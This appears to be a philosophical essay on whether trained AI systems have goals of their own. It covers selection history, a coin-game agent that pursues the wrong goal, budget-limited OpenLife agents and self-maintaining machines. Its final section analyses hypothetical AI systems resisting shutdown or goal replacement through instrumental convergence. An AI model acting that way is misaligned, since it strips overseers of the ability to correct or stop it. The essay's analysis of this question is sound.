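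## Does training give a machine purposes of its own?

Butlin's claim that reinforcement learning produces agents depends on how a system came about, not on whether it maintains itself. It belongs with the main rival to the organisational account, the view that things get their purposes from a history of selection or learning. If that view is right, a machine that does not maintain itself could still have a purpose.

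### Why zebras have stripes

On Wright's definition, a heart is for pumping if it is there because it pumps. But a gas leak that persists because it knocks out the scientists who could fix it would then also be for knocking them out. Butlin notes that Christopher Boorse used a similar example to object to Wright's definition in 1976.

In the 1980s the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a narrower account, the selected-effects account, which specifies how an effect must help to explain a trait. On this account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because, unlike pumping, it didn't help earlier hearts spread. The leak has no function because it didn't descend from earlier leaks that were selected for their effects.

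Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, gives the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. Zebras have stripes today because earlier stripes kept flies away, and striped zebras outbred plain ones as a result. This effect came before the stripes it explains, so the explanation doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one.

On this account, a trait's history determines its function, even if the trait can no longer perform it. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, so it is malfunctioning. Spawning also has a function in salmon, even though it ends the salmon's self-maintenance, because salmon that spawned left descendants.

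### Selection within one lifetime

Millikan and Neander required some form of copying, such as reproduction, for a trait to have a function. Garson thinks this restriction is arbitrary. Neurons don't have offspring, but some last longer than others because of their shape or connections, and he thinks this can give them new functions. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one. If the piercing cry persists for that reason, its function is to bring him.

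Garson defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population. He argues that people accept the older account because it explains why traits exist and allows for malfunction, and that the extended account does both without requiring traits to be copied.

Critics reply that the theory covers too much. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson answers by defining a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. One rock's hardness usually makes no difference to how long another lasts. But pebbles in the surf grind each other down, so the rocks on some beaches may still count as a population.

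Some people would not call what happens in a brain Darwinian. Fernando and colleagues (2012) reviewed several theories of selection among neurons and connections, and found that most involve selection but nothing that copies itself with heritable variation. Whether such a process counts as Darwinian is an even sharper question for artificial neural networks.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

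Engineers usually adjust a network's weights by gradient descent, which *The New Associationism* (2026) describes as repeatedly computing the small adjustment that would most reduce the current errors.

Take a network with a single weight, w, that multiplies its input. Given the input 2 it should output 6, so the ideal weight is 3. The loss, which here is the squared error, is L = (2w − 6)². Each step changes the weight according to

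new w = w − η·dL/dw,

where dL/dw is the slope of the loss, in this case 4(2w − 6), and η sets the size of the step. If w starts at 1, the slope is −16, and with η = 0.05 the new weight is 1.8. The next step takes it to 2.28, and it continues towards 3 in smaller and smaller steps.

There is only one network here, whereas natural selection would need something more like ten networks with different weights, with the most accurate leaving the most copies. Training changed the weight to 1.8 without testing that value first, because the slope already showed which way to change it.

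*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) acknowledges the objection that the gradient biases the variation, but still counts gradient descent as selection. Goldstein and Levinstein think that, with or without this bias, selection creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They seem right. Even if mutations had favoured stronger hearts, hearts would still have spread because they pumped blood.

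The lack of competitors is a more serious problem. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) places these competitors inside the network. A large network with random weights contains many patterns of weights that are already slightly useful, and training strengthens those that reduce error and weakens others. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes a similar view, though it describes the selection as highly directed.

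These patterns affect each other's chances, as Garson requires. Once one pattern has corrected an error, less error is left to strengthen another. But training also creates patterns that weren't there at the start, just as it turned a weight of 1 into one close to 3. A single weight can also belong to many patterns, so it is often unclear what has persisted.

Butlin avoids the problem by not requiring a population. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he counts learning from feedback, along with natural selection, as a process by which a feature can persist because of its effects. In the example, the slope is almost zero once the weight is close to 3, so training keeps the weight there because it works. The gas leak still has no function, because neither process produced it. Shea includes both processes because they build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. Butlin adds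 that a learning process itself has a function, which comes from evolution or a designer.

So whether training gives a machine purposes of its own depends on the version of the theory. An account that requires copying excludes the training of a single network. Garson's extended account fits reinforcement learning better than text prediction. A reinforcement learner tries different actions, and those that bring high reward become more common, much like the infant's cries. Butlin's version covers both kinds of training.

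### How a system comes to have a goal

Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. In his view, a system gets a goal when training takes account of how its outputs affect later inputs and rewards. AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, might contain a pattern of activity whose function is to indicate pandas. But its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows.

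Suppose developers train an agent to play a video game whose levels run from left to right. The agent gets 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lies against the wall at the right-hand end.

One way to train it is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the training program moves this estimate towards

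R + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9. The step that touches the coin comes to be worth 10. The step before it earns nothing, but comes to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the one before that 8.1. Eventually the agent jumps over a pit near the start because jumping there leads to the coin many steps later.

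Explaining the jump therefore requires mentioning what the agent achieves over a whole level. Because the whole agent interacts with the level, Butlin attributes the goal to the agent and not to one of its parts. He also thinks the agent keeps its goal if the developers stop training it, because its actions still result from its past training. This matters for systems like the booking agent, whose weights don't change while it works.

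### The coin moves

Now the developers put the coin on a ledge halfway along the level. The agent runs past it and stops at the far wall. This case is modeled on a well-known experiment with a game called CoinRun. The table shows what each account implies about the agent's goal.

| Account | What is the agent's goal? | Has it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Probably touching the coin | Yes, though nothing in it is broken |
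| Organisational | It has no intrinsic goal, and its extrinsic goal is the coin | Yes, by the developers' standard |
| Optimisation, with the target set by the reward | Touching the coin | Yes |
| Optimisation, with the target that best predicts behaviour | Reaching the right-hand end | No |

On the organisational account, the agent has no stake in reaching either the coin or the wall, because neither helps to maintain it.

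The optimisation account gives two answers because it allows two ways of specifying a target. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a level and always runs right, and the coin is equally likely to be at either end. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the agent a score of 0 for reaching the coin and 0.69 for reaching the right-hand end. If the coin were always on the right, as in training, both scores would be 0.69.

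The selected-effects account favours the coin as the agent's goal because touching it caused the reward. If the developers had moved the coin during training, running to the wall would no longer have led to reward. The agent fails because its surroundings have changed in a way its training didn't prepare it for. It isn't malfunctioning, since all its parts work as they did before.

But this answer is less certain than it looks, because running right had several effects, each of which helps explain why the tendency persisted. It took the agent to the wall, where it touched the coin, and touching the coin raised the score that changed the weights. Butlin's wording suggests that greater reward is the goal and the coin is a means to it.

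Philosophers face a similar problem with toads. Goldstein and Levinstein report Neander's view that certain states in a toad's visual system represent small, dark, moving things, even though toads with those states did well because they caught flies. Someone could say that the agent's states are directed at the end of the level, although they lasted because they led to coins. Wright's distinction between the plankton's goal and the function of its behaviour suggests a compromise: running right has the function of getting the coin but the goal of reaching the end. That describes the case well, but it means that selection history fixes only the function, so something else must fix the goal.

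Another difficulty is that the same rewards can produce different agents. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) discusses research on how the training method influences which weight settings a network ends up with when many fit the same data. Two developers could use the same levels and rewards, and one might get an agent that looks for the coin while the other gets one that runs right. Both agents would have persisted because they touched coins. An account based only on what earned the reward gives them the same goal, yet they behave differently once the coin moves.

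The developers could settle this question by moving the coin around during training. Running right would then often fail, and only an agent that followed the coin would do well. But if every coin were yellow, training still wouldn't distinguish an agent that looks for coins from one that looks for yellow things.

### What a language model's states are about

The same ambiguity affects theories of meaning. Teleosemantics explains what a mental state represents by its function, and its standard versions take that function from history. If a certain kind of brain activity helped a frog's ancestors survive by carrying information about flies, the same activity in the frog today represents flies. It still represents flies when a drifting leaf triggers it, so the frog can be mistaken.

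Goldstein and Levinstein think training could give a language model states with functions of this kind. Tracking the world may be a good way to predict text. For example, a model that represents some physics should be better at predicting the next word in a physics textbook.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it hard to identify a function directed at the world in training whose only task is to supply missing words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for one in later training as well, because the human ratings that guide it typically reflect standards such as honesty or truthfulness. On this view, a state can persist because it helped the model say things that were true and not just likely.

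Raters can be wrong, however. If most of them believe that a famous general was unusually short, when he was of average height, training rewards the model for saying that he was short. Like the coin and the wall, truth and the raters' beliefs usually go together, and training doesn't show which of the two the model's states are supposed to track. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the states of a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that later training directs them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly argues that a language model's selection history gets its connection with the world from human raters.

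This argument is weaker when an automatic check supplies the reward. If a programming agent is rewarded when its code runs, the reward depends on what the code does, whatever anyone believes about it. The agent's states could then have the function of tracking how programs behave, though perhaps only in the respects the check tests.

### Whose purpose is it?

One objection is that the purposes training creates still belong to the designer. On this view, an agent rewarded for getting coins because its developers wanted coins has a purpose only in the way a hammer does. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies this view to language models, using Millikan's term "proper function" for what a model's designers intend it to do.

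*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) goes further and leaves out training history. It proposes that a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A part has the function of doing whatever helps the system do that, even if nobody knows about the part. Roman concrete, for example, lasted well in seawater because minerals in it formed tiny plates that resisted cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last, so the minerals had the function of forming plates.

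On this proposal, the coin agent's function depends on who is using it. If a games company uses it to check that players can reach the end of each level, it should run past the coin. The proposal is useful for engineers, who usually want to know how a part contributes to the task at hand. But the function can change when a user changes their mind, without anything in the agent changing, so we can't use the function to predict how the agent will behave.

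The selected-effects account most naturally makes the coin the agent's goal, which is what the developers wanted. A defender of the account could reply that the developers never wanted an agent that ignores coins, so its tendency to run to the wall can't be their purpose. Reaching the wall does look like a goal independent of the developers, but it is the optimisation account that identifies it as the goal, because it best predicts the agent's behaviour.

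Garson offers a better reply. He holds that even when selection involves minds, as when animals choose mates or people choose which artefacts to keep, the resulting functions depend on the history of selection and not on anyone's present wishes. For example, shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, but a sheepdog that rounds up ducks on its own isn't doing it for a shepherd.

Abram Demski makes a related point in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. If a purpose always belonged to whatever came earlier in this chain, human purposes would belong to evolution. Defenders of the designer objection can answer that evolution has no intentions, so human purposes don't belong to it. The agent's developers, however, did intend it to get coins.

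That answer doesn't explain the sheepdog, because shepherds had intentions too. A purpose can come from someone else's plan and still be the dog's own. The objection therefore needs another reason to treat the coin agent differently, and self-maintenance is the obvious candidate. An organisational theorist would say that dogs were already living things with goals of their own before anyone bred them to herd, while the coin agent was not alive and had no goals before it was trained. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose, without choosing among them: the designers' intentions, some machine equivalent of survival, and the combined system of people and machine.

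### Swampman

Organisational theorists can also repeat Maturana and Varela's objection that selection may explain why a trait exists, but not what it does in the system that has it now. Philosophers often test this with Swampman, an exact copy of a living person that forms in a swamp by chance. On the selected-effects account, his heart has no function because he has no ancestors, but on the organisational account it has one at once because it circulates the blood that feeds its own tissue.

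In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, also on LessWrong, Ramana, Steve and John find this hard to accept. Ramana argues that evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist, which is a different question from what gives a heart its function.

Defenders of historical theories have several replies. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Demski cites the philosopher David Papineau, who compares the theory to the claim that water is H₂O. Imagining a different liquid that behaves like water doesn't refute that claim, and imagining Swampman likewise doesn't refute a theory about real hearts. Demski also suggests that Swampman's thoughts would soon acquire meaning, because his brain would start correcting them as he looked around.

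One could instead drop the history requirement. Demski distinguishes things that a process has optimised from things whose structure looks optimised. The second standard includes Swampman, but it also implies that a cloud of gas has meaning if its particles happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant.

John tries to make this second standard precise. If someone spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into an almost solid sphere, the shortest description of the pile probably includes an instruction to find the pieces that fit together best. John says the pile is well modelled as optimised for fitting together if such a description is much shorter than any other. He thinks the same is true of a neural network trained to play Go, because stating its design and training objective takes much less space than listing all its weights, although the description must still account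 for the random starting weights. Steve objects that one can also describe a rock compactly by giving the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed. John replies that the comparison should take account of what an observer already knows. Two observers with different background knowledge could then reach different verdicts about the same network.

Ordinary training methods can produce a machine version of Swampman. Suppose the developers use supervised learning to train a second network to copy the coin agent's move in every situation. If the copying is perfect, both networks jump the same pits and run past the same coin. Butlin discusses imitations of this kind and holds that the original is an agent but the copy is not, because only the original's training depended on the results of its moves.

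This distinction makes sense as an explanation of why each network jumps. The original jumps because jumping led to coins in training, while the copy jumps because it was trained to imitate the original. If the developers resumed training with the coin on the ledge, the original might learn to collect it, while the copy would go on learning whatever moves they gave it to imitate. But if both networks have stopped learning, the difference in their histories doesn't affect what they do. Someone who wants to know how either will behave in a new level has to test it there or find out what its weights compute.

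## Could a self-maintaining machine be built?

On the organisational account, neither the coin agent nor its perfect copy has an intrinsic goal, whatever their histories, because neither maintains itself. But the definition of closure does not require carbon, cells or evolution, so the account implies that a machine would have an intrinsic goal if its activity maintained the parts it depends on. How hard such a machine would be to build depends on the version of the account.

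### What the machine would have to do

Some versions of the self-maintenance requirement are fairly easy to meet. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin et al., 2026) uses Mark Bickhard's distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. A candle flame's self-maintenance is simple because the flame keeps itself burning but can't do anything different when conditions get worse. A bacterium's is recursive because it can switch between activities in ways that keep it going, such as changing direction when it is swimming the wrong way.

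Self-manufacture is much harder, because the machine would have to make its own parts and assemble them. *Naturalizing relevance realization* describes what Hofmeyr calls the "starting problem", which is that parts that produce one another can't begin until they are all present. An engineer could solve this by supplying the first set of parts, much as a dividing cell supplies its daughters with theirs. Closure concerns how a system maintains its parts, so the first set can come from outside.

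The table applies the requirements to a robot that delivers parcels, starting with the least demanding.

| Requirement | Source | What the robot would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a variable in range | Cybernetics | Return to its charger before the battery runs flat |
| Simple self-maintenance | Bickhard; Mossio and colleagues | Run on a process that its own running keeps up, as a flame melts its own wax |
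| Recursive self-maintenance, or adaptivity | Bickhard; Di Paolo | Detect that it is nearing a limit beyond which it would fall apart, and do something different |
| Closure of constraints | Montévil and Mossio | Make or repair its parts by means of other parts that depend on them in turn |
| Closure with regulation | Bich | Also have parts that adjust this work to the circumstances |
| Closure to efficient causes | Rosen; Hofmeyr | Make all its working parts from raw materials, including the tools that make them |

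Barandiaran and Rama's theory would instead ask for a web of habits that sustain each other, whatever the robot's body is made of.

### Robots and learners with something to keep in range

Five years before he wrote about adaptivity, Di Paolo described simulated robots in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). Each had two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network connecting them. He used artificial evolution to select networks that drove the robot towards lights and kept the activity of their neurons within a set range. When a neuron's activity left this range, its connections began to change, and they stopped changing once its activity returned to the range.

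Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, so that the robots steered away from the lights. After a long period of disruption, some began to approach lights again, although their evolution had not included the swap.

These robots kept variables in range by changing their own workings, which resembles regulatory control. But a neuron outside its range was not harmed, because the range was only a number in the program. Selection also produced the link between keeping neurons in range and approaching lights. If Di Paolo had selected robots that avoided lights, the same mechanism could presumably have restored avoidance.

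Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in the 2010s, ties an agent's reward to its internal state. In a simple version, h is an internal variable such as body temperature, h* is its set point, and the drive D(h) = |h* − h| is the distance between them. The reward for each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = D(h before) − D(h after).

Suppose the set point is 37 degrees. An agent that warms from 35 to 36 earns a reward of 1, while an agent that warms from 38 to 39 earns −1. The same sunshine is therefore good for a cold agent and bad for a hot one, and no programmer has to list the cases. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ at each step, the total comes to

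D(h₀) − (1 − γ)·[D(h₁) + γD(h₂) + γ²D(h₃) + …].

So the agent earns the most reward by keeping its future deviations small, with the nearest ones counting most.

This is a good way to produce behaviour that resembles self-maintenance. But someone still chooses the set point, and the program that computes the drive runs equally well whether the agent's temperature is 37 degrees or 60. If the simulated agent "dies", the software starts another trial with the same policy.

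In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could be damaged and detect the damage. They hoped that a machine that had to look after a vulnerable body would develop something like feelings. A tear in such a robot's skin would be a real injury, unlike a variable leaving its set range. But the robot would not have made its own skin and might be unable to repair it.

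A robot with a skin that heals would go a step further. Suppose a pump circulates resin that seals cracks in the skin, and the skin keeps out water that would corrode the pump. Each would help keep the other working. This would look like closure over a few months, but after a few years the pump's bearings would wear out, and nothing in the robot would replace them.

### Software that replaces its own parts

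Replacing parts is easier in software. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues described the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), a design for software that produces and maintains its own components instead of relying on a programmer. The components are small executable models, each of which predicts what will follow from a situation or action. The system writes new models from experience and deletes those that keep predicting badly.

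An AERA system thus renews its knowledge while it runs, and its existing models influence which new ones it forms, so it does more than keep a variable in range. But it doesn't renew the program that runs the models or the computer underneath. Like the booking agent's memory files, the models also don't wear out.

### Six agents on a budget

Neither AERA nor a homeostatic learner has to obtain the resources it runs on. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often consider self-sustainability, where a system manages its own flow of matter and energy, to be out of reach for digital agents. *OpenLife* tried to get closer to it by making language-model agents responsible for their own running costs.

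Six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Five used models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the sixth used a locally run model. A timer woke each agent at intervals. The agent then read files it had written about who it was and how it should act, and it could rewrite them for its next waking. None of the agents had an assigned task. Each call to the model reduced the agent's budget, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

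The agents began with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a "basic income" of 15 dollars a day. Around day 79 an agent called sami turned its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

The researchers attribute this partly to websites that ask for a phone number or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), which make it hard for an agent to earn anything. They also attribute it to the agents, because they found that a model that competently solves problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to keep itself running.

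The agents did respond to the cost of staying active. At first the timer woke sami every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that sleeps longer when money is short changes its own workings in response to circumstances, as Bich's account requires of regulation.

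The researchers collected about 10,500 chat messages and 70,000 turns of model output. They counted a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages were rare at first, rose steeply after late April and eventually made up most of the total. In late April, however, the researchers had also stopped telling the agents that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation, and had begun telling them that they were artificial life, living in the real world. The rise may therefore show little more than that the agents followed their new instructions, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether this explains it.

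The agents' self-directed writing also became more distinct. A statistical measure of how well it fell into six groups rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, although the agents still sounded alike in conversation. Since each agent kept rereading its own notes, one would expect the topics they wrote about to drift apart whether or not anything they did helped them survive.

### Was the budget a condition of existence?

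The budget was partly real, because commercial providers charge for calls to their models and the agents would have stopped if nobody had paid. But the researchers set the opening balance, decided that running out would count as death, and changed the terms when the agents could not earn enough. For the agent with the local model, any charge per call was presumably only an accounting entry.

The allowance alone doesn't rule out self-maintenance. A cow fed by a farmer still maintains itself, because it turns hay into muscle, blood and the gut that digests more hay. The OpenLife agents, by contrast, spent their money on output from models and, like the booking agent, did nothing to renew the weights or chips. A payment could also have revived an agent a month after its account ran out.

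The files come closest to self-maintenance, because each waking agent rewrites the text that will shape the next one. The researchers call this a limited self-reconstructive loop and don't claim closure or autopoiesis. By the requirements in the table, OpenLife had a variable that the agents failed to keep in range, although they regulated to some extent how fast they used it.

### Strings of dust

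If software falls short because other people maintain its hardware, one might look for self-maintenance in lifeless matter instead. Hinrichs and colleagues propose dusty plasmas, gases of charged particles that contain tiny solid grains. The grains pick up charge and repel each other, but ions continuously stream onto them and rearrange the charge around each grain so that the grains attract at certain distances. They can then form strings and helices.

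According to Hinrichs and colleagues, the strings and the flow of plasma form a work-constraint cycle without any biology, because the strings channel the flow and the flow holds the strings together. If the flow stops, the strings fall apart at once. The researchers do not claim that the strings are alive, and they accept that laboratory plasmas lack closure in Rosen's sense, because outside equipment supplies the voltage and the gas. Plasmas in space might confine themselves, but nobody has established that they do.

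Even closure of constraints seems doubtful here, because this description contains only one constraint, the string, and one process, the flow. That makes the string more like a candle flame than a cell. Hinrichs and colleagues think that the string, unlike a flame, is recursively self-maintaining, because it changes shape when the flow changes. But water also changes its structure when it freezes, and it doesn't do so in order to stay in existence. They would need to show that the string's new shape holds together where the old one would have failed.

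They also propose ways to measure self-maintenance. Their measure of closure compares how well a system's own past predicts its future with how well its surroundings do. They tried this and two other measures on computer models of convection, which an outside flow drives, and of a chemical reaction whose spots grow and divide. They expected the chemical pattern to look more self-maintaining. The closure scores barely differed, at 0.95 for convection and 0.99 for the chemical pattern, and the differences on the other two measures were opposite to what they had predicted.

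Hinrichs and colleagues conclude that they measured the wrong feature of the patterns, and they do not claim to have measured a difference in closure. They did not apply these three measures to a plasma. Their statement that plasmas meet every condition for minimal physical autonomy therefore goes beyond their evidence, though experiments support the more basic conditions that energy flows through the plasma and that the plasma produces entropy.

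### Can a program simulate closure?

Some theorists think that no amount of engineering could make a machine self-maintaining as long as it runs on programs. They could mean that a program cannot simulate closure, that a program that simulates closure doesn't thereby have it, or that a physical machine controlled by programs could never achieve it. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

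Doubts about simulation go back to Rosen, who argued that an algorithm can capture a simple system completely, but only part of a system that contains a closed loop of efficient causes. Rubin and colleagues point out that "non-computable" has several meanings in this debate. It can mean that no algorithm could generate the system's behaviour, that no finite set of axioms could describe it fully, or that a computational model would leave out something an explanation of life or mind needs. Only the first meaning would rule out simulation in principle.

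It is easy to write a program with the toy cell's pattern of dependence. The membrane, enzyme and channel are each either working or not, and each works in a given hour only if the other two worked in the hour before. If all three work at the start, they keep working forever. If a poison stops one of them for an hour, all three will have stopped two hours later, and removing the poison doesn't restart them. The program also reproduces Hofmeyr's starting problem, because one or two working parts can never start the cell.

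A follower of Rosen would object that the programmer wrote the rules and nothing in the simulated cell produces them. Rubin and colleagues similarly object that in the first computer model of autopoiesis, from 1974, essential catalysts came from outside the system. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart tried to answer this kind of objection in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009). They used the lambda calculus, a mathematical language in which functions can take other functions as inputs and return functions as results. Its expressions can therefore describe functions that produce one another in a loop, and a computer can run these expressions.

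Rubin and colleagues reply that this model works only because it allows computations that never finish. If every computation had to stop, showing that a system has closure would require checking that all its loops close in a finite time. They argue that, for an arbitrary system, this amounts to solving the halting problem of whether a given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no single program can solve it for every program. They conclude that Rosen was right if computing means running programs that halt.

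The argument has two weaknesses. First, a problem can be easy in a particular case even if no method solves it in every case. One can check the toy cell by listing what each part depends on and trying the three ways of dividing the set in two. Second, a simulation does not have to stop. A traffic-light program runs until someone switches it off, and every step it takes is an ordinary computation. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists widely accept the 2009 model's notion of computability, and they call their own conclusions provisional. Their other objection, that the model's equations misrepresent Rosen's scheme, could still be correct. In that case the model would simulate some form of closure, but perhaps not Rosen's.

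They also use protein folding as an example. A cell needs folded enzymes to maintain itself, and they argue that enzymes can fold only within the organisation of a cell and that folding is therefore not algorithmic. They add that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, learned from structures measured in laboratories and doesn't match them perfectly. But imperfect prediction doesn't show that no algorithm could do better. And Christian Anfinsen's experiments around 1960 showed that at least one enzyme, ribonuclease, can refold in a test tube.

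### The problem of relevance

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), by Jaeger and four co-authors, has a different argument. It builds on Jaeger's point that an organism has to work out what matters before it can solve a problem, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list beforehand everything that might be relevant, and relevant things have no property in common.
2. An algorithm would need a defined set of options to search, but choosing that set is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end.
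3. So no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what is relevant.

Jaeger and his co-authors compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They accept that programs can mimic parts of what organisms do, but deny that a program could capture all of it.

The regress in the second step would affect organisms too if nothing stopped it, but in a bacterium inherited habits do. The article itself describes the bacterium's responses as evolved automatisms with few alternatives, produced by countless generations of trial and error. Training can also give a network habits about what to respond to, without anyone listing the options. The argument may well show that a complete formal theory of relevance is impossible, but a bacterium finds food without one, so the argument gives no reason to think that a program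 must do worse at the same task.

### Is a simulated cell a closed system?

Suppose a laptop simulates the toy cell perfectly. The simulated membrane is a pattern of charges in memory, and the laptop keeps working when the simulated cell dies, so it is natural to say that the simulation only represents the closure.

Hinrichs and colleagues support this by observing that one can pause a simulation indefinitely, whereas a string of dust vanishes when the flow stops. They regard the difference as philosophically decisive. But biologists freeze bacteria for years and revive them, and nobody concludes that the bacteria never maintained themselves. Hinrichs and colleagues also say that self-copying programs lack physical closure because they run on "equilibrium hardware". A running computer uses electricity and gives off heat, however, so it is not at equilibrium. Physical closure depends on whether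 that energy goes into renewing the parts that channel it.

A better reply on behalf of the simulation is that patterns of charge are physical things, and in a running program one pattern can affect how the chips rewrite another. If the program removes any pattern that the others fail to renew, the patterns may meet the literal definition of closure, like the two text files that had to keep rewriting each other. But this would be closure among stored data, which do nothing to maintain the computer that keeps them going. It would differ from a cell's closure because nothing in the laptop encloses any chemistry or builds a protein.

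Simulating closure, however accurately, does not by itself produce closure. Someone could work through the same simulation correctly with pencil and paper, and no part of the paper would maintain any other part. Whether a computer has closure depends on what maintains its physical parts, not on what its programs describe.

### Could a machine that runs programs achieve closure?

In a hypothetical factory on an uninhabited island, robots mine ore, refine it and make motors, solar panels, chips and more robots. The factory also makes the computers that control this work and copies the control programs onto them. When chips begin to fail more often, the programs shift production towards chips. After some decades, the factory has replaced every part its builders supplied.

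The programs in this factory would be constraints, like the DNA and messenger RNA in a cell, and other parts of the factory would maintain them. No robot would have closure on its own, so the rule about division would cause no difficulty. On the organisational account, the factory would have an intrinsic goal even if its builders had wanted it to make cars.

Rosen's argument does not exclude such a factory. According to Rubin and colleagues, he thought that John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines confused a universal computer with a universal constructor. Being able to compute any plan is different from being able to build anything, which is why the factory needs furnaces as well as computers. But its programs need not contain a complete model of the factory, any more than DNA contains a complete model of a cell, so the factory could work even if no algorithm could capture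 everything it does.

Jaeger and his co-authors define machines as physical implementations of algorithms and say that machines have only the purposes people give them. The factory is more than an implementation of algorithms, because its furnace linings crack and its bearings wear whether or not any program represents these changes. Jaeger and his co-authors also count societies and economies among the systems that contain Rosen's closed loops. Societies and economies depend on living people, so they don't prove that the factory is possible, but they suggest that a system can run many programs without losing its closure.

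Rubin and colleagues also worry that designers build their own choices and standards into any artificial system. But a newly divided cell also starts with an organisation it did not choose, and this doesn't make its goals extrinsic. An objector would have to explain why inheriting an organisation from an engineer is different from inheriting one from a parent cell.

The practical obstacles are enormous. Making a modern chip takes a worldwide chain of suppliers, so a closed factory would have to contain that whole chain or use much simpler computers. Rubin and colleagues see more promise in chemistry, particularly in protocells, simple artificial compartments with reactions inside them. Researchers can use protocells to study catalytic and metabolic loops, and to test when these loops would together produce everything the system needs to keep going. A protocell could in principle achieve closure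 without running a program.

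## What follows for self-preservation and shutdown?

On the organisational account, the self-building factory on the island would have its own continuation as a goal, so it might resist anyone who tried to switch it off. People who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown usually do so for another reason, because a system may have some different goal that it can reach only while it is running.

A system's reason to avoid shutdown is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued from microeconomics that an efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to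 stay on during a game, because it can't win once it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument for a wide range of goals.

### What each reason predicts

Suppose engineers give a drone the task of counting the birds in a forest. The drone has a reason to keep running as a means of completing the count, while the factory runs in order to keep itself going. These two reasons for continuing to run lead to different predictions.

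| Situation | Bird-counting drone | Island factory |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Accepts shutdown, because running longer adds nothing to the count | Resists, because it still has parts to maintain after making the last car its builders ordered |
| Shutdown serves the task | Switches itself off, for example if its motors are scaring birds away from sensors on the ground | Resists, even if its builders would get their cars sooner by closing it |
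| Engineers are about to replace the goal | Resists although it would keep running, because the bird count would never be finished | Accepts a change from cars to bicycles, as long as it can still maintain itself |
| Engineers want to pause the system overnight | Resists if the pause would make it miss a deadline | Accepts, if its parts will survive the night |

Whether the drone's goal favours continuing depends on the details of that goal. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a goal favours continuing only when the expected value of doing so exceeds that of accepting the interruption. If another drone could take over the count, continuing may not have the higher expected value. But a goal such as keeping the count up to date is never finished, so the drone would always have some reason to stay on.

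The predictions about the factory assume that it can detect an approaching shutdown and try to prevent it. A system can maintain itself without this ability. A lettuce, for example, does nothing to stop a gardener from picking it.

A programmer could also make staying on a final goal by giving the drone a point for every hour it stays on, much like the earlier formula for hours spent in a viable state. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) defines such agents this way, except that later times count for less, and contrasts them with agents that stay on to earn rewards for something else, such as counting birds. The drone rewarded for staying on would resist in the first two situations, like the factory. Unlike the factory, it would also resist an overnight pause, because it would lose points. It would still maintain none of its own parts.

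### Do language models avoid shutdown?

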